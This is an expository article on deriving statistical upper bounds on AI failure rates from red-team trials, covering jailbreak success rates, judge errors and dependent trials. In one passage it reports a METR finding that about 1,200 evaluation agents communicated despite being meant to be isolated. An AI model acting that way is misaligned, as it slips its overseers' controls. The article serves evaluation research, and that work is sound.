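# Probabilistic guarantees on AI failure rates from red-team samples

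## What it means to bound a failure rate from tests

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system fail. Developers do it before a release to find out whether a model will, for example, give dangerous instructions or leak private data. Many would also like to use the results to forecast how often the system will fail in use. A probabilistic guarantee is such a forecast. It uses the number of attempts and failures to set an upper limit on the failure rate, and it includes a figure for how reliable the method is. The same problem arose earlier in medicine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recalls that early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and that thalidomide was among the failures that followed.

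Suppose a developer has made 3,000 red-team attempts against a chatbot and none has succeeded. Let N be the number of trials, k the number of observed failures, and p the true failure rate, which is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated population, ends in the defined failure. A trial is whatever the developer counts once, in this case one attempt. Here N is 3,000, k is 0, and p is unknown. A system that never fails would certainly produce this record. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce it 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 3,000 would still produce it 37% of the time. With a rate of 1 in 500, only about one such test in 400 would show no failures.

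The developer first chooses the permitted error, β, and rules out any failure rate that would make the chance of a clean run smaller than β. If β is 5%, the upper bound, ε, is 0.0998% (one minus the N-th root of β), the largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.1%. According to Kaur, this claim requires at least 2,995 clean trials, and a limit of 1% requires at least 299.

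The claim includes a rate ε because the system may fail on some small fraction of cases, and an error β because the sample may be unrepresentative. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) mentions the extreme case of a random draw that returns the same item N times, from which nobody could generalize. With a fixed number of attempts, a developer can lower ε only by raising β, and vice versa. The same 3,000 clean attempts support a limit of 0.15% at 99% confidence and 0.23% at 99.9%. At 100% confidence, the only limit is that p is no greater than 1.

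### What the confidence refers to

Confidence, 1 − β, is the share of repeated test exercises in which the procedure gives a true bound. If the developer repeated the exercise many times on the same system, making 3,000 fresh attempts each time and computing a new bound from the results, at least 95% of those bounds would lie at or above p. The 95% describes the whole series of bounds, while the single bound the developer actually has is either true or false.

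The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that p is below 0.1%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the fundamental confidence fallacy. They quote Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who founded the theory, on whether one computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability: "The answer is obviously in the negative." Their simplest counterexample is a deliberately useless procedure that takes two measurements of some quantity. If the first is larger, the interval is the entire number line, and otherwise the interval is empty. The interval contains the true value half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the interval knows whether it is right.

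A less artificial example shows the possible consequences of this mistake. Suppose 1,000 systems are each tested with 3,000 attempts. Of these systems, 990 fail on 0.11% of attempts, just over the limit, and 10 fail once in a million. About 36 of the 990 weaker systems show no failures by luck, and the 10 better ones show none either. All 46 clean records give the same result, "p is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence", but p is above 0.1% for 36 of those systems. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, because the other 954 weaker systems failed at least once and received higher bounds, which were true. If instead 990 systems are of the better kind and 10 are of the weaker kind, fewer than one clean record in a thousand belongs to a weaker system. A developer can't tell from the 3,000 attempts which mix its system came from.

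The developer lacks a prior distribution, an assumption made before the test about which failure rates are likely. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that statisticians need a prior to compute an interval with a 95% probability of containing the true value, which they call a credible interval. The statistician Arthur Bowley made this point when Neyman first presented the theory of confidence intervals. On Bowley's reading, the 3,000 attempts show that either p is at most 0.1% or a result with less than a 5% chance has occurred. Weighing these two possibilities requires a judgment about p that the test does not supply.

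Kaur measures a test by how far its result can shift the odds between a hypothesis of elevated risk and one of acceptable risk. In the first mix above, a clean record cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of 27. Those odds began at 99 to 1, so even this strong evidence leaves them at between three and four to one.

The misreading is common even among specialists. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience. Even if the bound is true, "safe" is too strong a word. If p is 0.1% and the deployed system handles M = 1,000,000 comparable uses, the expected number of failures is 1,000.

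### Neither a proof nor a benchmark score

A proof that no failure exists would have to cover every input and every output. Engineers can prove this for some control systems with formal methods, algorithms that analyze a model of the system and certify that it never enters a forbidden state. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain why these methods do not readily fit language models. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, picking each token at random from a probability distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10^500 possible 100-token answers. Because the choice of tokens is random, the probability of a harmful answer is also rarely exactly zero, so a claim that no failure exists would usually be false as well as hard to check.

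Nazeri and colleagues can prove a lower bound on p for one fixed prompt. Their algorithm searches the branches most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The bound holds with certainty, since the unexplored branches can only add to this total. The upper bounds in their paper come from sampling and hold only at a chosen confidence.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal methods to guardrail classifiers, which are filters that label text as harmful or harmless. Its motivation is that red teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". The study checks whether three classifiers, trained for the purpose, would let through anything inside a mathematically defined region of harmful content. For box-shaped regions, every configuration had such a hole. The objection to red teaming is correct, but a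 sample-based bound already allows for it. An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate p restricts only how often attempts from the sampled population will hit a hole, so the bound can be true even when a hole has been proven to exist.

An attack success rate is a weaker statement than either. It is k/N, the fraction of attempts that a judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a trial counts as a failure) marks as successful. Zero successes in 30 attempts and zero in 3,000 both give a rate of 0%, but the upper bounds on p at 95% confidence are 9.5% and 0.1%. A verbal report that leaves out the number of trials has the same problem. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held under test, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.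 This is useful for comparing what attacks cost, but "held" puts no limit on p without a count of independent trials.

A large number of attempts does not by itself make a measured failure rate apply to other attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts and broke the models 157,308 times. The overall success rate was 2.8%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. If the attempts were independent, chance variation in the overall rate would be negligible. But only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, broke any model, so the successes cluster by person, and a group with other skills could produce a different rate from the same models.

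According to Kaur's summary, Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems. Kaur adds that a failed attack can be weak evidence of safety even if the attack usually succeeds against unsafe models. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 85% of campaigns against acceptable ones, where a campaign is one attacker's full series of attempts. One failed campaign then does little to show which kind of model was tested. Five failed campaigns with this attack are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign with an attack whose rates are 90% and 10%, even though both attacks have a published success rate of 90%.

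### Independent and exchangeable trials

The 95% holds only if the assumptions behind the computation are correct. The main assumption is that the 3,000 attempts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that the tester draws each one separately from one unchanging distribution. This assumption justifies raising 1 − p, the probability that a single attempt comes out clean, to the power of 3,000 to get the probability that all of them do. Rolls of a die are i.i.d., and so are attack prompts that a tester picks at random from a fixed library, returning each to the library before the next pick and running each in a fresh session on an unchanged system.

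Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Trials are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint probability. If exactly one of ten attack prompts breaks the system and a tester runs each prompt once in random order, the successful prompt is equally likely to come up in any position, so the trials are exchangeable. They are not independent, because after nine clean runs the tenth is certain to break the system.

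Dependence can also come from uncertainty about the system. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between two builds, one that fails on 10% of attempts and one that fails on 0.1%, and doesn't tell the tester which was chosen. At first, the chance of a failure is about 5%. One failure makes the weaker build almost certain, and the chance that the next attempt fails rises to about 10%. Yet a failure followed by a success is as likely as a success followed by a failure. Within either build, the trials are i.i.d. with its own p. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti generalizes the example to any infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no results, which behaves like i.i.d. trials whose p was picked at random once, beforehand. The bound still holds under this kind of dependence because the procedure works at least 95% of the time whichever p was picked.

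The bound does not hold if the odds of success change from one attempt to the next. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the previous reply, may well succeed more often later in the series, in which case the order of the attempts matters. Kaur counts the whole series as one trial.

### Scenario theory and tuned safeguards

All of this assumes that the system doesn't change after testing begins. In practice, developers who find 12 successful attacks among 3,000 attempts will adjust the safeguard (the filter or monitor meant to stop failures from reaching the world) until it blocks all 12. Rerunning the same 3,000 attempts then produces zero failures, but this is no longer a clean test because the safeguard was adjusted using those attempts. In the worst case, the adjustment blocks only those 12 exact prompts, and the failure rate on new attempts barely changes.

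Scenario theory deals with decisions fitted to a sample in this way. It came from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose exact properties are uncertain. A robust controller should meet its requirements for every possible version of the machine, which usually means infinitely many constraints and a problem too hard to solve. After a first paper in 2005, Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, proposed solving the problem for only a finite random sample of the constraints. They showed that the share of all constraints that the solution violates falls rapidly toward zero as the sample grows. In 2008 Campi and Simone Garatti proved a bound that is exact for a class of such problems.

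The guarantee has the same two parts, ε and β. In one example, Campi and colleagues tune a device that cancels noise in a system with uncertain parameters. They sample 5,206 versions of the system and choose the settings with the best worst-case result over the sample. They set aside no data for a separate test. The theorem guarantees that the settings do worse than that result on at most 1% of possible versions, with a β of one in ten billion. Each sampled case is called a scenario, and the chance that the decision fails on a new scenario from the same distribution is its violation probability. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) present *Scen-Opt*, a software toolbox for these computations, and stress that the user need not know the distribution.

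This makes the theory a natural candidate for red teaming. The scenarios are the attempts, the decision is the setting of the safeguard, and the violation probability is the failure rate of the tuned safeguard on new attempts. The theory also accounts for how much a decision depends on the sample it was fitted to. It measures this dependence by the decision's complexity, the smallest number of scenarios from which the same decision could be rebuilt, and the bound loosens as complexity rises. But the benchmark problems for Scen-Opt are physical ones, and the original theorem applies to a language model safeguard only under three conditions: exchangeability, convexity and an unchanged source of cases.

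The theorems assume i.i.d. scenarios, and exchangeability is the minimum requirement. Attackers who learn from their attempts can violate both. The original theorem also requires the safeguard's acceptable settings to form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable settings is also acceptable. The theorem relies on this property to connect the sampled cases to the unseen ones. The acceptable cut-offs for a filter's score can form a convex set, but the acceptable weights of a neural network generally do not. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) later extended the theory to learning in general under a different requirement.

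An unchanged source means that the cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the cases in the test. If they don't, a test can find no failures even when the failure rate in use is close to 100%. Kaur describes how this can happen when the failures lie in a region that testers almost never enter but users enter nearly all the time.

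## Defining a failure, a trial and the population they come from

A statement such as "p is at most 0.1%" is incomplete unless the developer says what p is the rate of. The developer has to decide which event counts as a failure, who or what judges it, which version of the system runs and with which settings, what counts as one trial, and which population the trials come from. Each of these decisions can change p even if the model stays the same, so the developer should make them before testing. A team that chooses its definition after seeing the results can choose the one with the fewest failures, and the calculation of ε doesn't account for this.

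### The failure event and the frozen system

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues separate the criterion for a failure from the judge that applies it. The criterion is what an ideal expert would decide, such as whether an answer breaks a company's policy, and the judge is an imperfect substitute for that expert. Their example of a precise but worthless criterion is that an answer fails if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule any judge could apply without error.

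Published criteria for failure differ widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, had people score answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. Under this rule, a partial answer full of caveats is a failure, and so are instructions that would not work, because the labelers assessed willingness to comply, not accuracy. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counted as a failure every answer that the judge did not label safe and coherent, including gibberish. A developer who cares only about usable instructions for serious harm needs a narrower definition than either, and will get a lower p from the same answers.

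The population needs an equally careful definition. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to state the distribution of harmful goals and the attacker's resources and knowledge. They also examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to violate providers' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless ones. Answers to the harmless prompts still count against a model's score.

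The system under test has to stay the same throughout the test, including its filters, standing instructions and sampling settings. One of these settings is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of settings, and collected 49 answers per prompt under each combination. The share of single answers that the judge counted as successful attacks stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one successful attack among the 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to a small value for others, and a small chance per answer makes at least one success likely over 49 answers. The effect of temperature therefore depends on whether the developer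 counts single answers or prompts with at least one success.

### Prompts, responses and conversations

The failure rate estimated from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, can depend heavily on what counts as a trial. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and for four of them it gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompt is the trial, k is 4 and N is 328. The observed rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the four is a count of prompts, not responses.

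Users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from the card. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The only other detail in the card is that the model went wrong in about half of its responses in one of the flagged cases.

A third rate is the share of conversations in which the model fails at least once. In its October 2026 summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of requests that would undermine elections. The model responded safely to all 300 harmful single messages. When a simulated user pressed it over several messages, it failed at some point in 1% of conversations through the developer interface and in 2% on claude.ai. The two results are consistent because the second test gave the model more chances to fail and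 used more persistent requests. A bound computed from the 300 single messages therefore does not apply to the rate per conversation.

Converting a failure rate over several attempts into a rate per attempt requires an assumption about how failures are spread across scenarios. On a test of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt would be 0.49%. If instead every attempt succeeded in 7.1% of the scenarios and none did in the rest, it would be 7.1%. The results by type of task suggest that failures are spread unevenly, with rates of 0.2% for coding and 24.4% for tasks in which the model operates a graphical interface. Anthropic avoids the need for an assumption by also plotting success within 1 and 10 attempts.

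It makes sense to define a trial in the same unit the developer will use to count M, the number of uses in deployment. A forecast for a million conversations needs conversations as trials, and a forecast about attackers who adapt needs whole campaigns.

### Trials that resemble one another

A developer could treat all 1,640 Claude 2 responses as trials, but five responses to one prompt tend to fail or hold together. Prompts that a tester writes from a common template have the same problem. The usual correction starts from the variance. Let the N trials fall into groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between two outcomes in the same group, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. One outcome has variance p(1 − p). The number of failures in a group has m times that variance from the outcomes taken singly, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The total is

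m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the outcomes were independent, the variance would be m · p(1 − p). Grouping multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. For m = 25 and ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide as much information as about 1,000/3.4 ≈ 294 independent ones.

The figure of 294 is approximate. The design effect corrects the variance, but the bound from a run with no failures depends on the probability of seeing none, which the variance does not determine. The exact binomial bound also requires a whole number of independent trials, and as Kaur notes, an effective sample size is not a count of independent trials.

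A beta-binomial model describes the dependence directly by giving each group its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a family of distributions between 0 and 1) with mean p and a spread set by ρ. Given that rate, trials within the group are independent. With a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that a group of m trials shows no failure is the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to m − 1. The developer raises this probability to the power of the number of groups and finds the p at which the result equals β.

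For a clean run of 1,000 prompts in 40 groups of 25, with ρ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the upper bounds are:

| Treatment of the 1,000 prompts | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.61% |
| 294 independent prompts | 1.0% |

The shortcut is too cautious in this case. Under the beta-binomial model, a few groups contain many failures, which raises the variance more than it raises the chance of a run with no failures. Other forms of dependence give different bounds. If the prompts in one group in ten all have the same outcome and the prompts in the other groups are independent, ρ is again 0.1 but the bound is 0.33%.

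A run with no failures also provides no information about ρ, so the developer has to estimate it from earlier tests that did produce failures, or assume a cautious value. In the worst case, ρ = 1, the 1,000 prompts amount to 40 trials and the bound is 7.2%. Kaur recommends publishing the exact bound on the raw counts next to one that models the dependence.

Whether grouping matters depends on the population the claim covers. Anthropic ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer scenarios, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 10,800 attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5. Repeated runs can count as separate trials in a claim about those 54 scenarios alone, but if the claim is about coding and computer tasks in general, the scenarios are a sample of 54. In that case, a within-scenario correlation of ρ = 0.1 would give a design effect of 20.9, making the 10,800 attempts equivalent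 to about 517 independent attempts.

The test setup can also make trials dependent. Broadwater treats repeated responses as independent but warns that shared model state or rate limits may correlate them and make the stated uncertainty too small. Running agents in separate sandboxes does not guarantee independence either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 evaluation agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

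### When attack success rates can be compared

Published attack success rates often mislead, mainly because people count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing the rates. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

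One of their cases is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. For the older attack, the researchers generated one answer per harmful request. For their own, they generated 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

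Repeating a plain harmful prompt many times can produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. An earlier evaluation reported that 31% of its harmful prompts succeeded on one try against Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack applied. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each prompt 50 times at a high temperature, counted it as successful if any answer was, and got 83%. The best of 17 attack methods in the earlier evaluation scored 88%. The judges differed, so the last two figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack that gets many tries should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

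The second condition can fail even if both teams count the same thing and use the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail on half of all attempts, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, so the measured failure rate averages 46%. For the second system those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate averages 60%. The judge has to miss failures at the same rate for both systems and wrongly flag harmless answers at the same rate, which equal accuracy does not guarantee.

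### Judges that miss failures

Changing the judge can affect the measured failure rate as much as changing the model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, attack success rates for the same two models differed by about 30% between two automated judges.

Missed failures are the dangerous error for an upper bound because they can make it too low. Let h be the fraction of real failures that the judge detects. If the judge raises no false alarms, it detects failures at a rate of hp, so an upper bound of ε on this rate means that p is at most ε/h. When the judge detects no failures in 3,000 attempts, the upper bound on p is 0.1% if the judge is perfect, 0.125% if it detects 80% of failures, and 0.2% if it detects half.

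False positives make the bound looser but do not invalidate it. If the judge flags a fraction f of harmless answers, the rate of flagged answers is hp + f(1 − p). The second term is never negative, so hp is still below ε and p is still below ε/h. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a safeguard for models that process audio, annotators labeled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe answers and 43 of the 314 safe ones, so h was about 98.4% and f about 13.7%. Such a judge would flag around 411 of 3,000 harmless answers, and the upper bound on p would be about 15%.

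The simplest remedy is for people to check every flagged answer. If all 411 prove harmless, k is 0 and only h remains to correct for. These checks can overturn a result. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people reviewed 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate according to the judge had the lowest after correction. That attack generates up to 10,000 variations per request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Four other judges, tested on a balanced subset of the answers, did little better than chance. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

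### Estimating the detection rate

People can estimate h by labeling answers that the judge has not preselected and calculating the share of real failures that the judge caught. The review of 6,642 flagged answers can't be used to estimate h, because it left out everything the first judge had missed. The *SARSteer* paper gives the false negative rate as 3 in 500, but for estimating h the rate is 3 in 186, because only 186 of the answers were unsafe.

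The estimate of h is uncertain, so the developer needs a lower limit for it. Both this limit and ε must be right for the final bound to hold, so a developer who wants 95% confidence overall can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong. For a clean run of 3,000 attempts, ε then rises from 0.100% to 0.123%. If the judge has caught 183 of 186 failures, the lower limit on h is 95.4%, and the bound on p is 0.123%/0.954, or 0.129%. If people have labeled only 20 failures and the judge caught all 20, the estimate of h is 100% but its lower limit is 83%, and the bound rises to 0.148%.

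Finding failures to label is the harder part. If p is 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 answers will contain one failure on average. In practice the developer has to collect failures from weaker models or older attacks and assume that the judge would detect new ones at the same rate. This is a strong assumption, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the accuracy of judges varied with the attack, the model under attack and the topic. The judge may well be more likely to miss an unfamiliar kind of failure.

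Several recent methods correct a judge's score in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If q is the fraction of answers that the judge flags, then

p = (q − f)/(h − f).

A judge with h = 0.7 and f = 0.1 flags 16% of answers when the true failure rate is 10%, and the formula turns the 16% back into 10%. Their confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in q, h and f. They simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels each time. Intervals computed from the raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the corrected intervals contained the true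 value 95% to 99% of the time for six models. The method still works if failures are more common in the labeled set than in the test set, provided that h and f are the same in both.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. The method converts that limit into the share of answers the judge would flag. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true failure rate of 25% corresponds to flags on 30% of answers. Because h and f are estimates, the observed share must be some way below 30% to pass the test. The main simulation used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. The judge's labels helped only when the judge was good enough, and with a poor judge, the 100 human labels worked better alone.

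A more general method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a labeled subset. It usually detected a safe system more often than the method of Feng and colleagues. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to several common statistical tests. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores produced spurious findings even when the judge agreed closely with people. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest at "almost perfect" agreement. Arawjo's software reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 human labels.

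None of this transfers easily to rare failures. Feng and colleagues prove their error control only up to a term that shrinks as the samples grow, and they warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare. A limit of 25% is also far above the 0.1% in the chatbot example. If f is 5% and the developer estimates it from 100 harmless answers, the estimate's standard error is 2.2 percentage points, more than twenty times the limit the developer wants to establish. For failures this rare, it is more practical to have people check every flagged answer and then divide by a lower limit on h, because f drops out of the calculation.

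## Bounding the failure rate of a system that is not changed

The simplest bound applies to a system that stays the same throughout testing and use. It also assumes i.i.d. trials and a judge that makes no mistakes. The chatbot's limit of 0.1% came from setting the chance of a clean run equal to the permitted error:

(1 − ε)^N = β, which gives ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

Taking logarithms gives a quick estimate. The left side becomes N ln(1 − ε), which is close to −Nε when ε is small, so ε is roughly ln(1/β)/N. At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of their examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). None of the first 167 patients who received a new contrast agent for X-rays had a serious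 reaction, so the bound is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so 167 patients are too few to show that the new one is as safe. That would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

The rule slightly overestimates the exact bound. At N = 30, it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

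Solving for N instead gives the number of clean trials a developer needs, ln β / ln(1 − ε). At 95% confidence, this is the 299 and 2,995 already mentioned for limits of 1% and 0.1%, and 299,572 for a limit of 0.001%. Software engineers sometimes want a failure rate of one in a billion, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing this by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than lowering the limit. For a limit of 0.1%, 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean trials, 99% takes 4,603, and 99.9% takes 6,905.

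The formula contains nothing about the system. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) use bounds of this kind for simulated robots and stress that the bounds hold however complex the system is, provided that the runs are i.i.d. and the simulator matches reality. They also show that a developer who picks the best of several candidates has to correct for the choice. Suppose a developer gives each of ten builds 3,000 trials and releases one that had no failures. Any of the ten could have avoided failures by luck, so the developer has to divide β by ten, which raises the 95% bound from 0.10% to 0.18%.

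### Tests that produce failures

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson extended the same reasoning to any number of failures in 1934. Their upper bound is the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, with k failures or fewer, would have probability β. Writing C(N, i) for the number of ways to choose which i of the N trials fail, ε solves

Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) = β, with i running from 0 to k.

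When k is 0 the sum has a single term and the equation reduces to the one for a clean run. For larger k there is no simple formula, but any statistics package can solve it. These are the numbers of trials that support three limits at 95% confidence:

| Observed failures (k) | Trials for a limit of 1% | Trials for a limit of 0.1% | Trials for a limit of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
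| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | about 630,000 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | about 775,000 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | about 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,959 | about 1,696,000 |

One failure raises the number of samples needed to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1% by more than half. Each later failure adds somewhat fewer samples, and the bound moves closer to the observed rate. The bound is almost five times the observed rate with one failure and 1.7 times with ten.

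The developer has to fix N in advance. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify control policies trained by trial and error, calculates that 45 clean episodes support a limit of 5% at 90% confidence. It suggests adding episodes only if certification is still possible after the early results. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound is not valid when results determine the number of trials. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials and extends the test to 473 if exactly one fails. A system with a failure rate just over 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises the probability of a false claim from 5% to about 7.6%.

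With a fixed N, the bound is often more likely to hold than its stated confidence. If p is 0.05% and N is 3,000, the bound always holds, because even a run with no failures gives a bound of 0.0998%. The chance that the bound is wrong comes close to 5% only for certain values of p. This gap is unavoidable because k is a whole number. According to Vincent and colleagues, no method can improve on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound without adding artificial randomness.

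Published intervals are often two-sided, with β split equally between the upper and lower limits. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.123%. The lower limit is 0 until the first failure, and Nazeri and colleagues give this as one reason for computing their lower bounds by searching instead of sampling.

### What exchangeability alone gives

If the trials are only exchangeable, a developer can still bound the probability that every test passes and then at least one use fails. Suppose that the N tests and M uses are exchangeable as a single sequence, as they would be if the developer collected N + M real requests and picked N of them at random for testing.

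The proof needs one fact about exchangeable sequences, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) state in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on a family of methods for measuring uncertainty in predictions. Given the collection of results, their order is a random shuffle. Let F be the number of failing cases among all N + M. If F is 0, the bad outcome cannot happen. If F is 1, it happens when the single failure lands among the uses, which has probability M/(N + M). If F is 2, both failures must land there, and the probability is

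M/(N + M) × (M − 1)/(N + M − 1).

Each further failure multiplies the probability by another factor below 1. With 3,000 tests and 1,000 uses, the probability is 25% for one failure, 6.2% for two and 1.6% for three. The joint probability is therefore at most M/(N + M) for any distribution of F, and it equals this bound when exactly one failure exists.

Keeping M/(N + M) at or below 5% requires at least 19 tests for every use. The 3,000 attempts on the chatbot would be enough for 157 uses, and a million uses would require 19 million tests.

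The same fraction appears if the judge gives each case a harm score. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) shows that the ranks of several new cases among the old ones follow a Pólya urn, a scheme in which each draw makes a repeat of its result more likely. If no two scores are equal, the first use scores below the worst test with probability N/(N + 1). If it does, the second also does with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2), and so on. The product of these probabilities over all M uses is N/(N + M), so the chance that some use is worse than every test is exactly M/(N + M).

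This result differs so much from the rate bound mainly because it concerns a stronger claim, that no use will fail. A limit on p still allows rare failures. If p is 0.0998%, then "p is at most 0.1%" is true, yet the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is 63%. The stronger claim gets harder to support as M grows, even with i.i.d. trials. The joint probability is then (1 − p)^N × [1 − (1 − p)^M], and keeping it under 5% for every p takes about seven tests per use. Assuming i.i.d. trials therefore reduces the ratio of tests to uses from 19 to seven, but the number of tests must still grow in proportion to the number of uses.

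The two results also average over different things. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) distinguishes a marginal guarantee, which covers one new case and averages over the sample as well, from a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which covers any number of new cases given the sample at hand. For M = 1, the exchangeability result is marginal. It implies that the chance that all 3,000 tests pass and the next use fails is at most 1 in 3,001, but not that p is at most 1 in 3,001.

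M/(N + M), here 5%, bounds the probability that all the tests pass and a failure then occurs in deployment. It is not the probability of a failure once the tests have passed. If exactly one of the N + M cases fails and all the tests pass, the failing case is certain to be among the M uses.

An appendix to *Self-guaranteed measurement-based quantum computation* (2016), which is about testing quantum devices, derives a bound on the next case's failure probability that does take the clean result into account. Either the clean run had a probability of at most 5%, or the next case fails with a probability below 19/N. For 3,000 tests, that is 0.63%, over six times the limit for i.i.d. trials. In the worst case, a sequence of 3,001 cases has about a 95% chance of containing exactly one failure and otherwise contains none. No infinite exchangeable sequence can behave like this, and the 3/N limit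 still applies to infinite exchangeable sequences.

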